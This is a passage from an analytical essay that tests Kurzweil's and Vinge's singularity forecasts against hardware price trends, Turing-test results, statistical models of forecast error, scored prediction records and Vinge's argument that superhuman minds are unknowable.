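A thousandfold error adds a delay of ten doublings, and a millionfold error adds only twenty. Because the delay grows with the logarithm of the error, even huge errors look harmless. But the delay is also proportional to the doubling time, and Kurzweil's eight years for a thousandfold error assume a doubling time of less than ten months. The table compares his figures with the delays at longer doubling times.

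| Estimate too low by | Kurzweil's figure | Doubling every year | Every 19 months | Every 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 8 years | 10 years | 16 years | 25 years |
| 1 million times | 15 years | 20 years | 32 years | 50 years |
| 1 billion times | 21 years | 30 years | 47 years | 75 years |

The doubling time averages nineteen months on Kurzweil's own updated chart, while Epoch AI found two and a half years for general graphics processors. At the slower rate, a thousandfold underestimate of the brain's computing power would move the singularity from 2045 to 2070. A large mistake about the brain would therefore make little difference to Kurzweil's forecast only if he was right about the growth rate, which turned out to be the weaker of his two assumptions.

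Whether $1,000 now buys the computing power of a brain depends on the estimate of the brain's power. The best-value graphics cards of 2023 came close to Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴, in the decade he had predicted. The Nvidia chip that Kurzweil mentioned in 2024 fell short of his own estimate of 10¹⁶ by a factor of 20, and of the higher estimate of 10¹⁹ by a factor of 20,000. Closing the larger gap would take about 36 years at one doubling every two and a half years.

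These delays also apply only if the budget is fixed. Someone who needs a thousand times more computing than $1,000 buys can spend $1 million instead of waiting, and AI companies have spent far more than that.

### Where the software was supposed to come from

Kurzweil did not consider hardware sufficient, so he also had to explain where the software would come from. In the 2001 essay, he set a high standard for the software. Human-level ability, as he described it, includes musical and artistic talent, creativity, moving through the physical world, and responding appropriately to emotion.

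He thought the best source was the brain, whose design people could copy. Researchers could start with a frozen brain, cut it into very thin slices and record every neuron and connection in each slice. Scanners that work from outside the skull would improve until they could do the same for a living brain. By 2030, billions of robots the size of blood cells would travel through the brain's capillaries and scan it from inside. Researchers would turn the scans into working models of each region and run them on computers.

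Kurzweil again used exponential growth to show that this would happen in time. In AI Impacts' reconstruction of his argument, the resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year, the databases of scans and models were doubling about as fast, and working models followed soon after the data. AI Impacts points out that he never compared this progress with hardware progress or measured it in years. He showed at most that the software would improve quickly, but a forecast for 2029 requires an estimate of how much improvement is enough. Doubling the data about the brain also does not necessarily double how well it is understood.

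He also argued from the size of the human genome that the brain is simple enough to copy. The genome contains about 800 million bytes of information, which he thought would compress to between 30 and 100 million bytes because so much of it repeats. The connections in an adult brain would take about 10¹⁸ bits to describe, roughly a billion times as much. Most of the detail in a brain must therefore come from growth and learning. Engineers would have to recover only the short design in the genome, and the machine could then learn the rest.

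This is a good argument that the design is short, but a short design can still be hard to find. The genome also needs a living cell to build a brain, and researchers would have to understand the years of chemistry involved before they could read the design from the code.

### The complexity brake

In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed the software premise in an MIT Technology Review article, "The Singularity Isn't Near". They accepted that hardware might keep improving but argued, in a passage reproduced in *Existential risk from AI*, that "without having a scientifically deep understanding of cognition, we can't create the software".

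Allen and Greaves doubted that scientists would understand the brain as soon as the forecasts required. The more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialized knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. Allen and Greaves called this the complexity brake. It resembles the finding of Bloom and colleagues that each doubling of chip density takes more researchers than the last, but Allen and Greaves had no measurements to support it. They added that major discoveries come irregularly. For example, nobody could have predicted when scientists would discover that the brain can rewire itself.

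AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* lists three routes to the software: understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three unlikely to succeed by 2045. Duplicating a brain would take more than a scan, because a working copy also requires knowing how each part behaves. Building an equivalent from scratch faced the same obstacle, and AI research did not seem to them to be improving exponentially. AI Impacts objected that these claims were too vague to support a date, because nobody can conclude that 2045 is too soon without measuring how slow progress is and how far away the goal is.

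A week later, Kurzweil (2011) complained in *Kurzweil responds* that Allen had apparently not read the book whose title he was paraphrasing, since the article cited only the 2001 essay and did not address the book's arguments. He again used the genome to argue against the complexity brake. If every circuit in the brain had its own design, the designs would need far more information than the genome can hold, so the brain must repeat a limited number of patterns many times.

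Lincoln Cannon, a transhumanist writer, objected on different grounds in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011). He argued that people can scan and simulate a system without understanding it, so the singularity does not have to wait for a theory of the mind.

On the brain, Allen and Greaves have been closer to the truth. In 1986 biologists published the first complete wiring diagram of an animal's nervous system, that of a worm with 302 neurons. The first for an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons, followed in 2024. The number of neurons mapped therefore doubled about every four years, and at that rate a wiring diagram of the human brain, with 86 billion neurons, would come after 2100. Two data points are weak evidence of a trend, and better machines could speed up the work a great deal, but Kurzweil's forecast required a doubling every year. The worm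 also supports the warning about duplication, because nearly four decades after its wiring diagram was published, there was still no computer simulation that behaved like the real animal.

### Trained networks instead of copied brains

Allen and Greaves were wrong about what followed from this. AI became capable by the third route, and nobody had to understand cognition first.

Large language models, the systems that changed the field, are neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random. During training, the network receives some text and predicts what comes next. A program then adjusts every parameter slightly to make the correct continuation more likely, and repeats this over trillions of words. In later rounds, developers reward the model for good answers and correct solutions. They choose the network's general layout and the training material,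 but they don't write the rules by which it translates a sentence or solves an equation. They still understand only part of how the finished models work. Cannon was therefore right that understanding could come later, although scanning played no part in building these models.

Kurzweil emphasized brain scanning, but in the 2001 essay he also described training massive neural networks to understand language. He expected computers to read on their own by the 2010s, after which people could have them read "all of the world's literature". That is a fair description of how companies later trained language models. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he wrote that copying the brain was not the only route to strong AI. But he called this route the "most compelling scenario", and his argument that the software would be ready in time depended on it.

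Engineers took an early idea for neural networks from the brain and got the rest from mathematics and experiment, though a defender could say the networks are copied from the brain. Neural networks descend from a simplified model of the neuron that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published in 1943. The standard training method, backpropagation, sends corrections backward through the network. Kurzweil himself wrote in his 2005 book that this is infeasible in a real brain because the necessary backward connections do not seem to exist.

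Events support Kurzweil and Moravec much better on the importance of computing power. Moravec thought AI had progressed slowly for decades partly because researchers' computers were stuck at about one million instructions per second. When their machines reached 100 times that speed in the 1990s, robots began to succeed at tasks such as long-distance driving. The same thing happened on a larger scale after 2012, when neural networks, an old idea, improved greatly as companies trained them with more computing power and data.

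However, the forecasters expected a machine to need the computing power while it thinks, and a language model needs surprisingly little to run. Kimi K2, a Chinese model from 2025, has a trillion parameters but uses only about 32 billion of them for each word or piece of a word. At two calculations per parameter and 50 pieces per second, it performs about 3 × 10¹² calculations per second, a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. The comparison favors the model, which handles only text, while a brain also has to see and move.

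Training Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ calculations, which would take a brain about 1,600 years at Kurzweil's figure of 10¹⁶ per second. Kurzweil mainly planned to copy a brain, whose design evolution had already worked out, whereas a network that starts from random numbers has to get everything from its training. When AI arrived therefore depended on how much a company would pay for one enormous training run, and depended little on the price of hardware equivalent to a brain, which Kurzweil used to set his dates.

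This makes his success with the date hard to interpret. By 2023, his price curve overestimated the computing power a dollar could buy by a factor of about 150, but much higher spending made up for the error. The software also came from a different method than the one he expected. He was right that enough computing power would bring capable AI in roughly the 2020s, but the calculation behind his 2029 date doesn't explain why it did.

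### The 2029 forecast in late 2026

The strong form of Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 is an AI that can do everything a human can. By late 2026 the best AI systems could prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and could often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. In some fields they were well past the level of most people, but their abilities were still uneven. The clearest gap on Kurzweil's 2001 list was moving through the physical world, since robots remained far less capable than people at ordinary household work. The strong forecast had not come true, but with three years left it no longer seemed far-fetched. Allen and Greaves, who thought the singularity would be "a very long time coming", had not expected this much progress so soon.

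Kurzweil also made a narrower forecast with formal rules. In 2002 he bet Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, which Alan Turing proposed in a 1950 paper, a questioner exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. The stake, $20,000 according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), goes to a charity of the winner's choice.

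Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the procedure. Three judges each interview four candidates, one computer and three people, by text message for two hours apiece. That comes to 24 hours of interviews in a single trial, and a session has at least three trials. All the candidates may invent a life story. The computer has to meet two conditions:

- At least two of the three judges decide that it is human.
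- When the judges rank the candidates from least to most human, the computer's median rank is at least as high as that of two of the three people.

A committee with one member from each side and a neutral third member chooses the judges and settles the details. The rules do not state how many of the trials in a session the computer must pass, so the committee might have to decide that.

The length of the interviews sets the bet apart from most Turing tests. In 2014 the organizers of one contest announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed the Turing test. Kurzweil could have claimed victory, but he tried the chatbot himself, found it lacking and published the transcript. He expected a long period of dubious claims before a computer really passed.

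Large language models have done much better. *Who are you?* (2026) reviews the results. In an online game with more than 1.5 million players, people chatted for two minutes with a stranger or a bot and recognized the bots only 60 percent of the time. In a test with one candidate at a time, judges took the best version of OpenAI's GPT-4 for a human in 49.7 percent of games, but correctly identified actual humans in 66 percent.

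Turing's version is harder for the machine, because the judge also questions a real person and can compare their answers. Jones and Bergen (2025) ran this version with newer models in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. They told GPT-4.5 to play a particular kind of person, and judges picked it as the human in 73 percent of games. Guessing would have given 50 percent, so the judges found the model more convincing than the real people. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports another pass in the same kind of test, conducted in Finnish. Most of the participants already used language models, 18 percent of them every day, so inexperience with chatbots does little to explain the result.

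Temtsin (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, got the opposite result. With no time limit, only one participant mistook GPT-4 for a human, and Temtsin concluded that claims that models had passed the test were premature. Participants needed more than five minutes to decide, which suggests that short tests favor the machine. But GPT-4 is older than GPT-4.5, so the time limit may not fully explain the difference.

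None of these studies used the two-hour interviews that the bet requires, which give a judge time to return to earlier answers, teach the candidate a new game or look for the mistakes that language models typically make. Their results also depended heavily on the instructions given to the model. Kurzweil argued in the 2005 book that no set of tricks could get a machine through a properly designed test without fully human intelligence. To pass as an ordinary person, a modern model also has to hide how quickly it can write and how many subjects it knows, a problem he did not dwell on.

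The bet was still open in late 2026. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus about it, and by 2025 they gave Kurzweil an 85 percent chance of winning. The site also had a forecast for when a machine would pass a similar long test, in which well-informed judges try to expose it. The median date was May 2029, only months before Kurzweil's deadline.

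## How far ahead can a trend be forecast?

When Kurzweil published 2045 as the date of the singularity, it was forty years away. The event horizon school holds that the arrival of minds smarter than humans sets the limit of prediction. But forecasts would have a limit even if no such mind ever appeared, because they get less accurate the further ahead they extend. The predictability horizon is the distance at which the likely error becomes larger than the user can tolerate, so it depends on the user as well as the subject. A company budgeting for new computers may need to know next year's price to within 10 percent, while someone who asks when cheap computers will match the brain can tolerate an error of a factor of ten.

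### Errors that multiply and errors that add up

The idea of a horizon comes from the study of chaos. A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially, so that two nearly identical starts soon lead to completely different results. Angelidis, Makris and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Can We Trust Chaos?*, trace the term to the British mathematician James Lighthill, who in 1986 apologized for having misled the public about how predictable Newton's laws make the world. Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, in *Predictability*, give the horizon as

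T ≈ (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ)

Here δ is the error in measuring the starting state, Δ is the largest error the user can accept, and λ is the rate at which errors grow. The forecast horizon depends on δ only through its logarithm, so better measurement extends it very little. One example is the sequence produced by repeatedly replacing a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). The error doubles at every step on average, so each extra decimal digit of accuracy adds only 3.3 steps to the horizon. A computer that works with 16 digits stops matching the true sequence after about 53 steps. Doubling that horizon requires 32 digits, which means a starting value ten quadrillion times as accurate.

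A chaotic system can still be predicted far ahead if errors in the forecast grow slowly. Weather forecasts are useful for about two weeks, but astronomers can predict the orbits of the planets, which are also chaotic, for tens of millions of years.

Computer prices are unpredictable for a different reason. In a chaotic system, all the uncertainty is in the starting state, and the system multiplies it. Today's price of a computer is known almost exactly, but each year brings new surprises, such as an invention, a shortage or a price war, and their effects add up.

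### A random walk with a slope

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, built a model of this second kind of uncertainty. They treated the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the natural logarithm of the cost, μ is its average yearly change (negative when costs fall), and n is a random shock of typical size K. Without shocks, the cost would follow a perfect exponential. Each year's change starts from the previous year's cost, so a bad year sets the technology back permanently. Drawing a straight line through a chart of past prices is more optimistic, because it assumes that prices will soon return to the line.

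To make a forecast, the two researchers started from the latest cost and extended the average slope of the last m years. For a forecast τ years ahead, the expected squared error is

error² = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from the shocks. They partly cancel, so the error they cause grows only as the square root of the forecast distance. The second term comes from misjudging the slope, and this error grows in proportion to the distance. It exceeds the first once the forecast covers a longer period than the record. A longer record shrinks the second term, but even an infinitely long one would not remove the first.

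If a technology's shocks are half as big, it can be forecast up to four times as far ahead. By contrast, in a chaotic system whose errors double at every step, halving the starting error extends the forecast by only one step.

Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to polystyrene and Japanese beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each past year, they used only six years of prices up to that point to forecast up to 20 years ahead. They then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with what had happened.

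The errors grew with distance in the way the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Farmer and Lafond therefore let each shock carry over partly into the next year, with a strength θ:

error² = K²/(1 + θ²) × [(1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m) − 2θ]

One distribution described the results for all 53 technologies when θ was set to 0.63, a value chosen to match the errors. Progress was slightly slower than forecast over the longest periods, though few records were long enough to test this. Longer records gave better forecasts, as expected if slopes stay roughly constant.

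The main alternative is an experience curve, in which cost depends on the total number of units ever made rather than on the date. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two methods and found that their forecasts mostly erred in the same direction and by similar amounts. This is unsurprising because production of most of these technologies has grown roughly exponentially.

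### Ten years ahead and forty

Transistors are a good example for computing. Their cost record covers 38 years, or 37 yearly changes. The logarithm of the cost fell by an average of 0.50 a year, equivalent to a 39 percent yearly fall in cost. The typical yearly shock to the logarithm was 0.24.

For a forecast ten years ahead, τ + τ²/m is 10 + 100/37, or 12.7. Its square root is 3.56, and multiplying by 0.24 gives an error of 0.86 in the logarithm. Allowing for runs of good and bad years raises this to 1.15, a factor of 3.2 in the cost. If the cost in the tenth year is 3.2 times the forecast, it will take another 1.15/0.50, or 2.3, years to fall to the forecast level at the usual yearly change of 0.50 in the logarithm.

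| | 10 years ahead | 40 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast fall in cost | 150-fold | 490 million-fold |
| Typical error in cost | factor of 3 | factor of 20 |
| Typical error in the date | 2.3 years | 6 years |
| Error in cost, 95 percent range | factor of 10 | factor of 400 |
| Error in the date, 95 percent range | 4.6 years | 12 years |

Someone who can accept a typical error of a factor of two can forecast a little over four years ahead, or 28 years if a factor of ten is acceptable. As with errors about the brain's computing power, the error in the date is much milder than the error in the cost, which helps anyone dating the singularity from a hardware curve. If the trend keeps behaving as it has for forty years, the date will probably be right to within about a decade.

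The result depends on which record the forecaster uses. Memory chips had almost as steep a trend as transistors but larger shocks (K = 0.38). Their forecast dates are typically off by 4 years when the forecast is made ten years ahead, and by nearly 11 years when it is made forty years ahead.

Kurzweil's error was larger than this model would suggest. If computer prices are as noisy as transistor prices, a 150-fold shortfall after 22 years should happen in about one of every 200 forecasts. The error came from the growth rate he assumed. An early version of Nordhaus's study found yearly growth of 55 percent since 1940. Applying that rate to Kurzweil's value for 2000 gives a 2023 forecast of 6 × 10¹³ calculations per second for $1,000, a little under half the actual figure. Some of that accuracy is luck, since even a good forecast that far ahead is typically wrong by a factor of seven, but it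 also fits Farmer and Lafond's finding that longer records give better forecasts.

### What the formula leaves out

The model has no term for a lasting change in the slope, which statisticians call a structural break. Farmer and Lafond knew that their data contained several breaks, and their measured errors include the effects. They concluded that breaks are not so large or so common as to make forecasting impossible. This holds on average over many technologies, but a forecast for a single one can still be far off. When clock speeds stopped rising, the chip industry's forecast for 2018 turned out about ten times too high, even though the trend behind it had been steady for decades.

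Farmer and Lafond's choice of technologies may also make the errors look smaller than those a forecaster would have faced. They dropped 13 technologies whose full records showed no clear improvement. One was nuclear electricity, which became more expensive, and a forecaster at the start of the nuclear age could not have known to leave it out. They tested forecasts of up to 20 years, so the figures for 40 years extend the error formula to twice the longest range they tested.

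### The population equation that reached infinity in 2026

A curve can fit two thousand years of data closely and still give a false date. In 1960 the Austrian-born physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois collected 24 estimates of the world's population, from the time of Christ to 1958. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people are different because they communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might overcome hazards better and grow faster. They let the growth rate rise with the number of people, which produces hyperbolic growth. The best fit was

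N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The estimates typically differed from the curve by only 7 percent. But as t approaches 2026.87 the denominator falls to zero, and the population becomes infinite.

That decimal falls in mid-November, and the researchers announced doomsday for Friday, November 13, 2026, von Foerster's birthday. Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End* describes the exact day as an attempt at humor. The fit could not identify a particular day, since its margin of error was five and a half years. According to TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D*, von Foerster did not really believe in an infinite population but wanted to draw attention to population growth and the need to control it. Sciencing reports that Ansley Coale replied in 1961 that most of his fellow demographers had taken the paper for a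 joke.

For more than thirty years, the joke did well.

| Year | Equation | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion |
| 1994 | 5.6 billion | 5.7 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 7.0 billion |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.9 billion |
| start of 2026 | 205 billion | 8.3 billion |

Willms points out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead of schedule in 1994, halfway to the date. Stuart Umpleby's website lists later papers, including "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" from 1987.

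By then the trend had been broken for about twenty years. The equation requires the growth rate to keep rising, from 1.5 percent a year in 1960 to 3 percent in 1994. The actual rate peaked at a little over 2 percent in the 1960s and then fell. But the population had at first grown faster than the equation required, so the total stayed above the forecast until the 1990s. The forecast still looked on track to people who compared totals, though they could have seen the change decades earlier by looking at growth rates. The slowdown in computer prices was easy to miss on century-long charts for the same reason.

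*End of the world in 2026?* attributes the failure to the equation's lack of any limit on resources. However, growth slowed because families chose to have fewer children as incomes, schooling and access to contraception improved, not because the world ran out of food or space. Women had about five children each in the 1960s and now have a little over two, which is close to the average that von Foerster and his colleagues had recommended.

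The same page shows that a doomsday around 2100, with a different exponent, also fits the data reasonably well, so the data don't determine the date precisely. Von Foerster and his colleagues had calculated that Napoleon could have predicted doomsday to within 30 years, and that they could predict it to within about ten. These margins assume that the equation is right, so they leave out the largest source of error. The margins in Farmer and Lafond's model have the same problem whenever a trend breaks.

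### How Kurzweil's predictions scored

Kurzweil also made hundreds of predictions, with dates, about everyday technology, and these test his judgment more broadly than one curve can. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, his record was worth checking because his business ventures depended on his credibility. One of them, Singularity University, charged $15,000 for a nine-day course.

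Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, graded the 147 predictions for 2009 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He counted 115 as entirely correct and 12 as "essentially correct", because he expected those 12 to come true within a few years. Together, these two groups make up 86 percent of the predictions. He rated 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong.

Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, reports a much lower score. He split the same chapter into 172 statements and asked volunteers from LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. According to *Assessing Kurzweil the gory details*, each volunteer worked through the statements in random order, and Kurzweil's predictions had two extra years, until 2011, to come true. Volunteers were also told not to give him the benefit of the doubt on vague wording and not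 to mark him down for obvious predictions. Nine people made 531 assessments, of which 42 percent were "true" or "weakly true".

A second group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, used nearly the same rules but chose which statements to rate. In 2020, 34 LessWrong volunteers rated 105 statements about 2019 from the same book.

| Raters | Predictions for | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
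|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| LessWrong volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| LessWrong volunteers | 2019 | 24% | about 65% |

The volunteers' figures are shares of all the ratings they gave, so statements rated by more people count more. Kurzweil's row leaves out the predictions he called partly correct.

Much of the disagreement is about what the predictions meant. Kurzweil had written that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and he counted phones in pockets and music players pinned to blouses as examples. He also defended his prediction that most portable computers would have no keyboards by including cameras and MP3 players. These devices do contain computers, so they fit the literal wording, but few readers in 1999 would have pictured a camera. He had a better case on translating telephones.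 By his account, none were on sale in June 2009, but by December they were popular phone apps.

The score also depends on how the rater divides the text. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong counted this as two predictions, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true. A reader who required every part of a prediction to be right put Kurzweil's success rate at 10 to 20 percent. Many predictions depend on one another. A forecaster who expects faster chips can state this as one prediction or as five, and all five will succeed or fail together.

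*Kurzweil’s predictions’ individual scores* lists the average rating of each prediction for 2019 and how much the raters disagreed. All the raters judged five predictions false, all about convincing virtual reality, including three-dimensional phone calls and simulated touch. One of the best-rated predictions was that people would protect their privacy with nearly unbreakable encryption while databases stored almost their every move. Two others, that most meetings and most teaching would take place remotely, were false in 2019 but came true a few months later because of the pandemic, whereas Kurzweil had expected better technology to cause the change.

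The drop from 42 to 24 percent is as expected if errors grow with distance, although the predictions for 2019 were also more ambitious. Some readers suspected that Kurzweil was mostly right but too early. One thought progress was more likely to be happening at half the predicted speed than running a fixed ten years late. Half speed would roughly fit the hardware record. Another reader noticed that Kurzweil had predicted hardware and biology less accurately than software. Computers built from carbon nanotubes had not arrived by 2019, but speech recognition and machine translation had, even though the methods of 1999 gave little reason to expect them.

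A low score does not by itself make Kurzweil a bad forecaster, because nobody knows what a good one would have scored on the same questions. In *Futurist predictions*, the programmer Dan Luu gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3 percent, but one person's marks for Kaku are hardly comparable with a group's marks for Kurzweil. Armstrong called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster with "very poor self-assessment". Kurzweil was slightly too cautious about chess, predicting in the 1980s that a computer would beat the world champion by 1998, when it happened in 1997.

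### Recent forecasts that expected too little

Forecasts made in the mid-2020s have mostly erred in the other direction, by underestimating AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. The public and the superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, though not by much. What they expected in six months generally took six to 18 months.

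In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would solve 32 percent of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most forecasters expected less. AI reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. Most forecasters also thought it would take until the end of 2026 for AI to succeed four times out of five at tasks that take a skilled person three hours, but it did so in April. The largest error was in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems.

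There were exceptions. Todd's forecast of AI companies' revenue may prove too high, and he and most others correctly predicted that AI would have little effect on total employment and output by then. One-year forecasts also did well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent, and the actual result was 40.7 percent. Forecasters were fairly close on most other tests, though they underestimated AI's performance on a cybersecurity test by 20 percentage points.

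These results cover a short period, and the misses are not independent, since one acceleration in AI explains many of them. Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. First, he had read benchmark scores as if they rose in a straight line, when an early rise from 2 to 4 percent represents as much progress as a later one from 10 to 20. Second, progress sped up in 2024 and continued at the faster pace, but in early 2025 he could not tell whether it would last, so he often predicted something halfway between the old pace and the new one.

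Kurzweil did the opposite and extrapolated from the fastest decade on record, just before hardware progress slowed. Farmer and Lafond's tests support using long records, which would have improved his forecast and made Todd's worse. Forecasters cannot use their formula to tell in advance whether a recent change of pace is a run of good years or a lasting change in the trend.

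## Can people foresee what minds smarter than theirs will do?

Longer records and better data reduce the statistical errors in a forecast, but Vinge believed that no amount of data would let people predict what happens after minds smarter than humans arrive. He told Kelly in *Singular Visionary* (1995), an interview for Wired magazine, that he called their arrival a singularity because "things are completely unknowable beyond that point".

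### The wall and the goldfish

Vinge encountered this problem as a science fiction writer. In a 1983 article for Omni magazine, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity*, he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own and that the world would then "pass far beyond our understanding". He argued that a story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between, because only a setback on that scale would keep the world intelligible. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a version of his NASA paper, describes writers who felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place unknowable civilizations millions of years away, but now their most careful extrapolations reached the unknowable soon.

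The limit of prediction was at first a limit on what writers could imagine, and Vinge turned it into a claim about what anyone can know. He argued mostly by analogy. Earlier inventions had changed the world, but an intelligent person could still understand it. He told Wired (2012) that people could explain the modern world to Mark Twain but not to a goldfish, and he expected humans to end up in the goldfish's position. In Reason's *Superhuman Imagination*, an interview from about 2007, he compared humans' grasp of later events to a flatworm's grasp of opera.

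Vinge used "weak superhumanity" for a humanlike mind that runs very fast and "strong superhumanity" for a mind that is better in kind. Speed alone would not make a mind better in kind. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight even after a thousand years of dog life. Strongly superhuman minds might differ from people as much as people differ from dogs.

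An analogy does not explain why prediction should fail. Vinge gave a brief reason in a 2001 interview with Locus magazine, when he said that "the creative impetus would not be from us". The missing step is in the strong claim that Yudkowsky attributed to the event horizon school, and it becomes the second premise of the full argument:

1. Minds smarter than humans will make the decisions that shape the world.
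2. To predict what a mind will do, a person must be at least as smart as that mind.
3. So people cannot predict what the world will be like after such minds arrive.

### The chess test

Yudkowsky illustrated the second premise with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. A player who could always predict Deep Blue's next move could play as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves. A weaker player therefore cannot always predict its moves. The same proof appears on LessWrong for a superintelligence, with the caveat that it does not rule out every kind of prediction.

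The proof depends on how much time the predictor has. Deep Blue's programmers were much weaker players than their machine, but they knew its rules exactly and could in principle have worked out any of its moves by hand. The computer examined about 200 million positions per second, or 36 billion in three minutes. A person checking one position per second would need more than 1,100 years to work out a single move. Damien Sullivan, who debated the subject with Vinge in 1998, believed that a broad-minded human could understand anything a superior mind did, given enough time and data. He may be right, but an understanding that takes centuries to reach would come too late to be useful as a forecast.

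Predicting the winner is much easier than predicting the moves. Chess players have ratings calculated from their past results, and the usual formula for the stronger player's expected score is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is the difference between the two ratings, a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. With a difference of 400 points the stronger player should score 0.91 per game, and with 800 points 0.99. Someone who has never played chess can look up both ratings and make this forecast without being able to name one good move.

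Yudkowsky developed the point in essays he published in 2008. In his example, an amateur watches a grandmaster and writes down an honest probability for each possible next move. A second player then picks its moves at random, using those probabilities. The amateur's forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but the amateur should expect the grandmaster to win and the random player to lose. Even if the random player had an even chance of matching the grandmaster on each move, it would match forty moves in a row only about once in a trillion games, and a single blunder can lose a game. The amateur's confidence in the grandmaster therefore comes from knowing that the grandmaster chooses every move in order to win, not from the forecasts of single moves.

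To make this kind of forecast, people need to know the player's goal and strength. In chess, the goal is set by the rules. Strength is harder to judge when a new kind of player has no record. Before the Go champion Lee Sedol played the program AlphaGo in 2016, he and most other professionals expected him to win easily, but he lost four games out of five. In the second game, AlphaGo made a move that commentators at first took for a mistake. After the match, people could easily forecast the winner of AlphaGo's games, but its moves surprised them as much as before.

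Chess also has limits that hold for players of any strength. For example, a player with only a king cannot checkmate. Four kinds of prediction are therefore possible, and the argument affects them differently.

| What people want to predict | Example in chess | Does the argument rule it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | The next move | Yes, if the prediction has to be exact every time |
| Outcomes | The winner | No, if people know the goal and which side is stronger |
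| Limits | A lone king cannot give checkmate | No |
| What life will be like | How a champion experiences the game | It does not deal with this |

The conclusion does not follow, because the second premise is true only of exact actions while the conclusion covers the whole future. Vinge's defenders can reasonably reply that people can predict who will win a chess game without knowing which pieces the winner will sacrifice. If much smarter minds ran the world, people would want to know what would happen to them, and that could depend on those minds' methods as much as on the final result.

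### What Vinge's critics thought could be known

*A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998) describes the most thorough early debate, which took place in 1998. Robin Hanson, an economist then at Berkeley, invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, and 13 did. Vinge replied to each, and an open discussion followed from September 6 to 20 on the email list of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists. Vinge was used to people doubting that machines could ever equal humans, but this time the most frequent objection was to his claim that superhumans would be unknowable.

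Hanson criticized the comparison of people trying to understand a superhuman mind to goldfish trying to understand people. The comparison assumes that minds can be ranked by ability and that no creature understands anything about one ranked far above it. In Hanson's view, goldfish fail to understand people because they cannot think abstractly, whereas people can, and also have sciences that deal with minds. A mind with general concepts can understand at least the outline of a much more capable one. People also work in groups, and organizations already manage systems that no single member understands. Hanson expected the future to become gradually harder to predict with distance, as it always has, and described this as a "fog of possibilities" rather than a sharp wall.

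Another participant had compared people before the singularity to children trying to understand adults. Hanson (1998) wrote in an earlier email to the list that this comparison supported his side, since nearly all children come to understand the adult world. But children manage this partly because their brains grow into adult brains, and adult society changes slowly enough for them to catch up. Neither condition has to hold for people trying to understand a superhuman mind.

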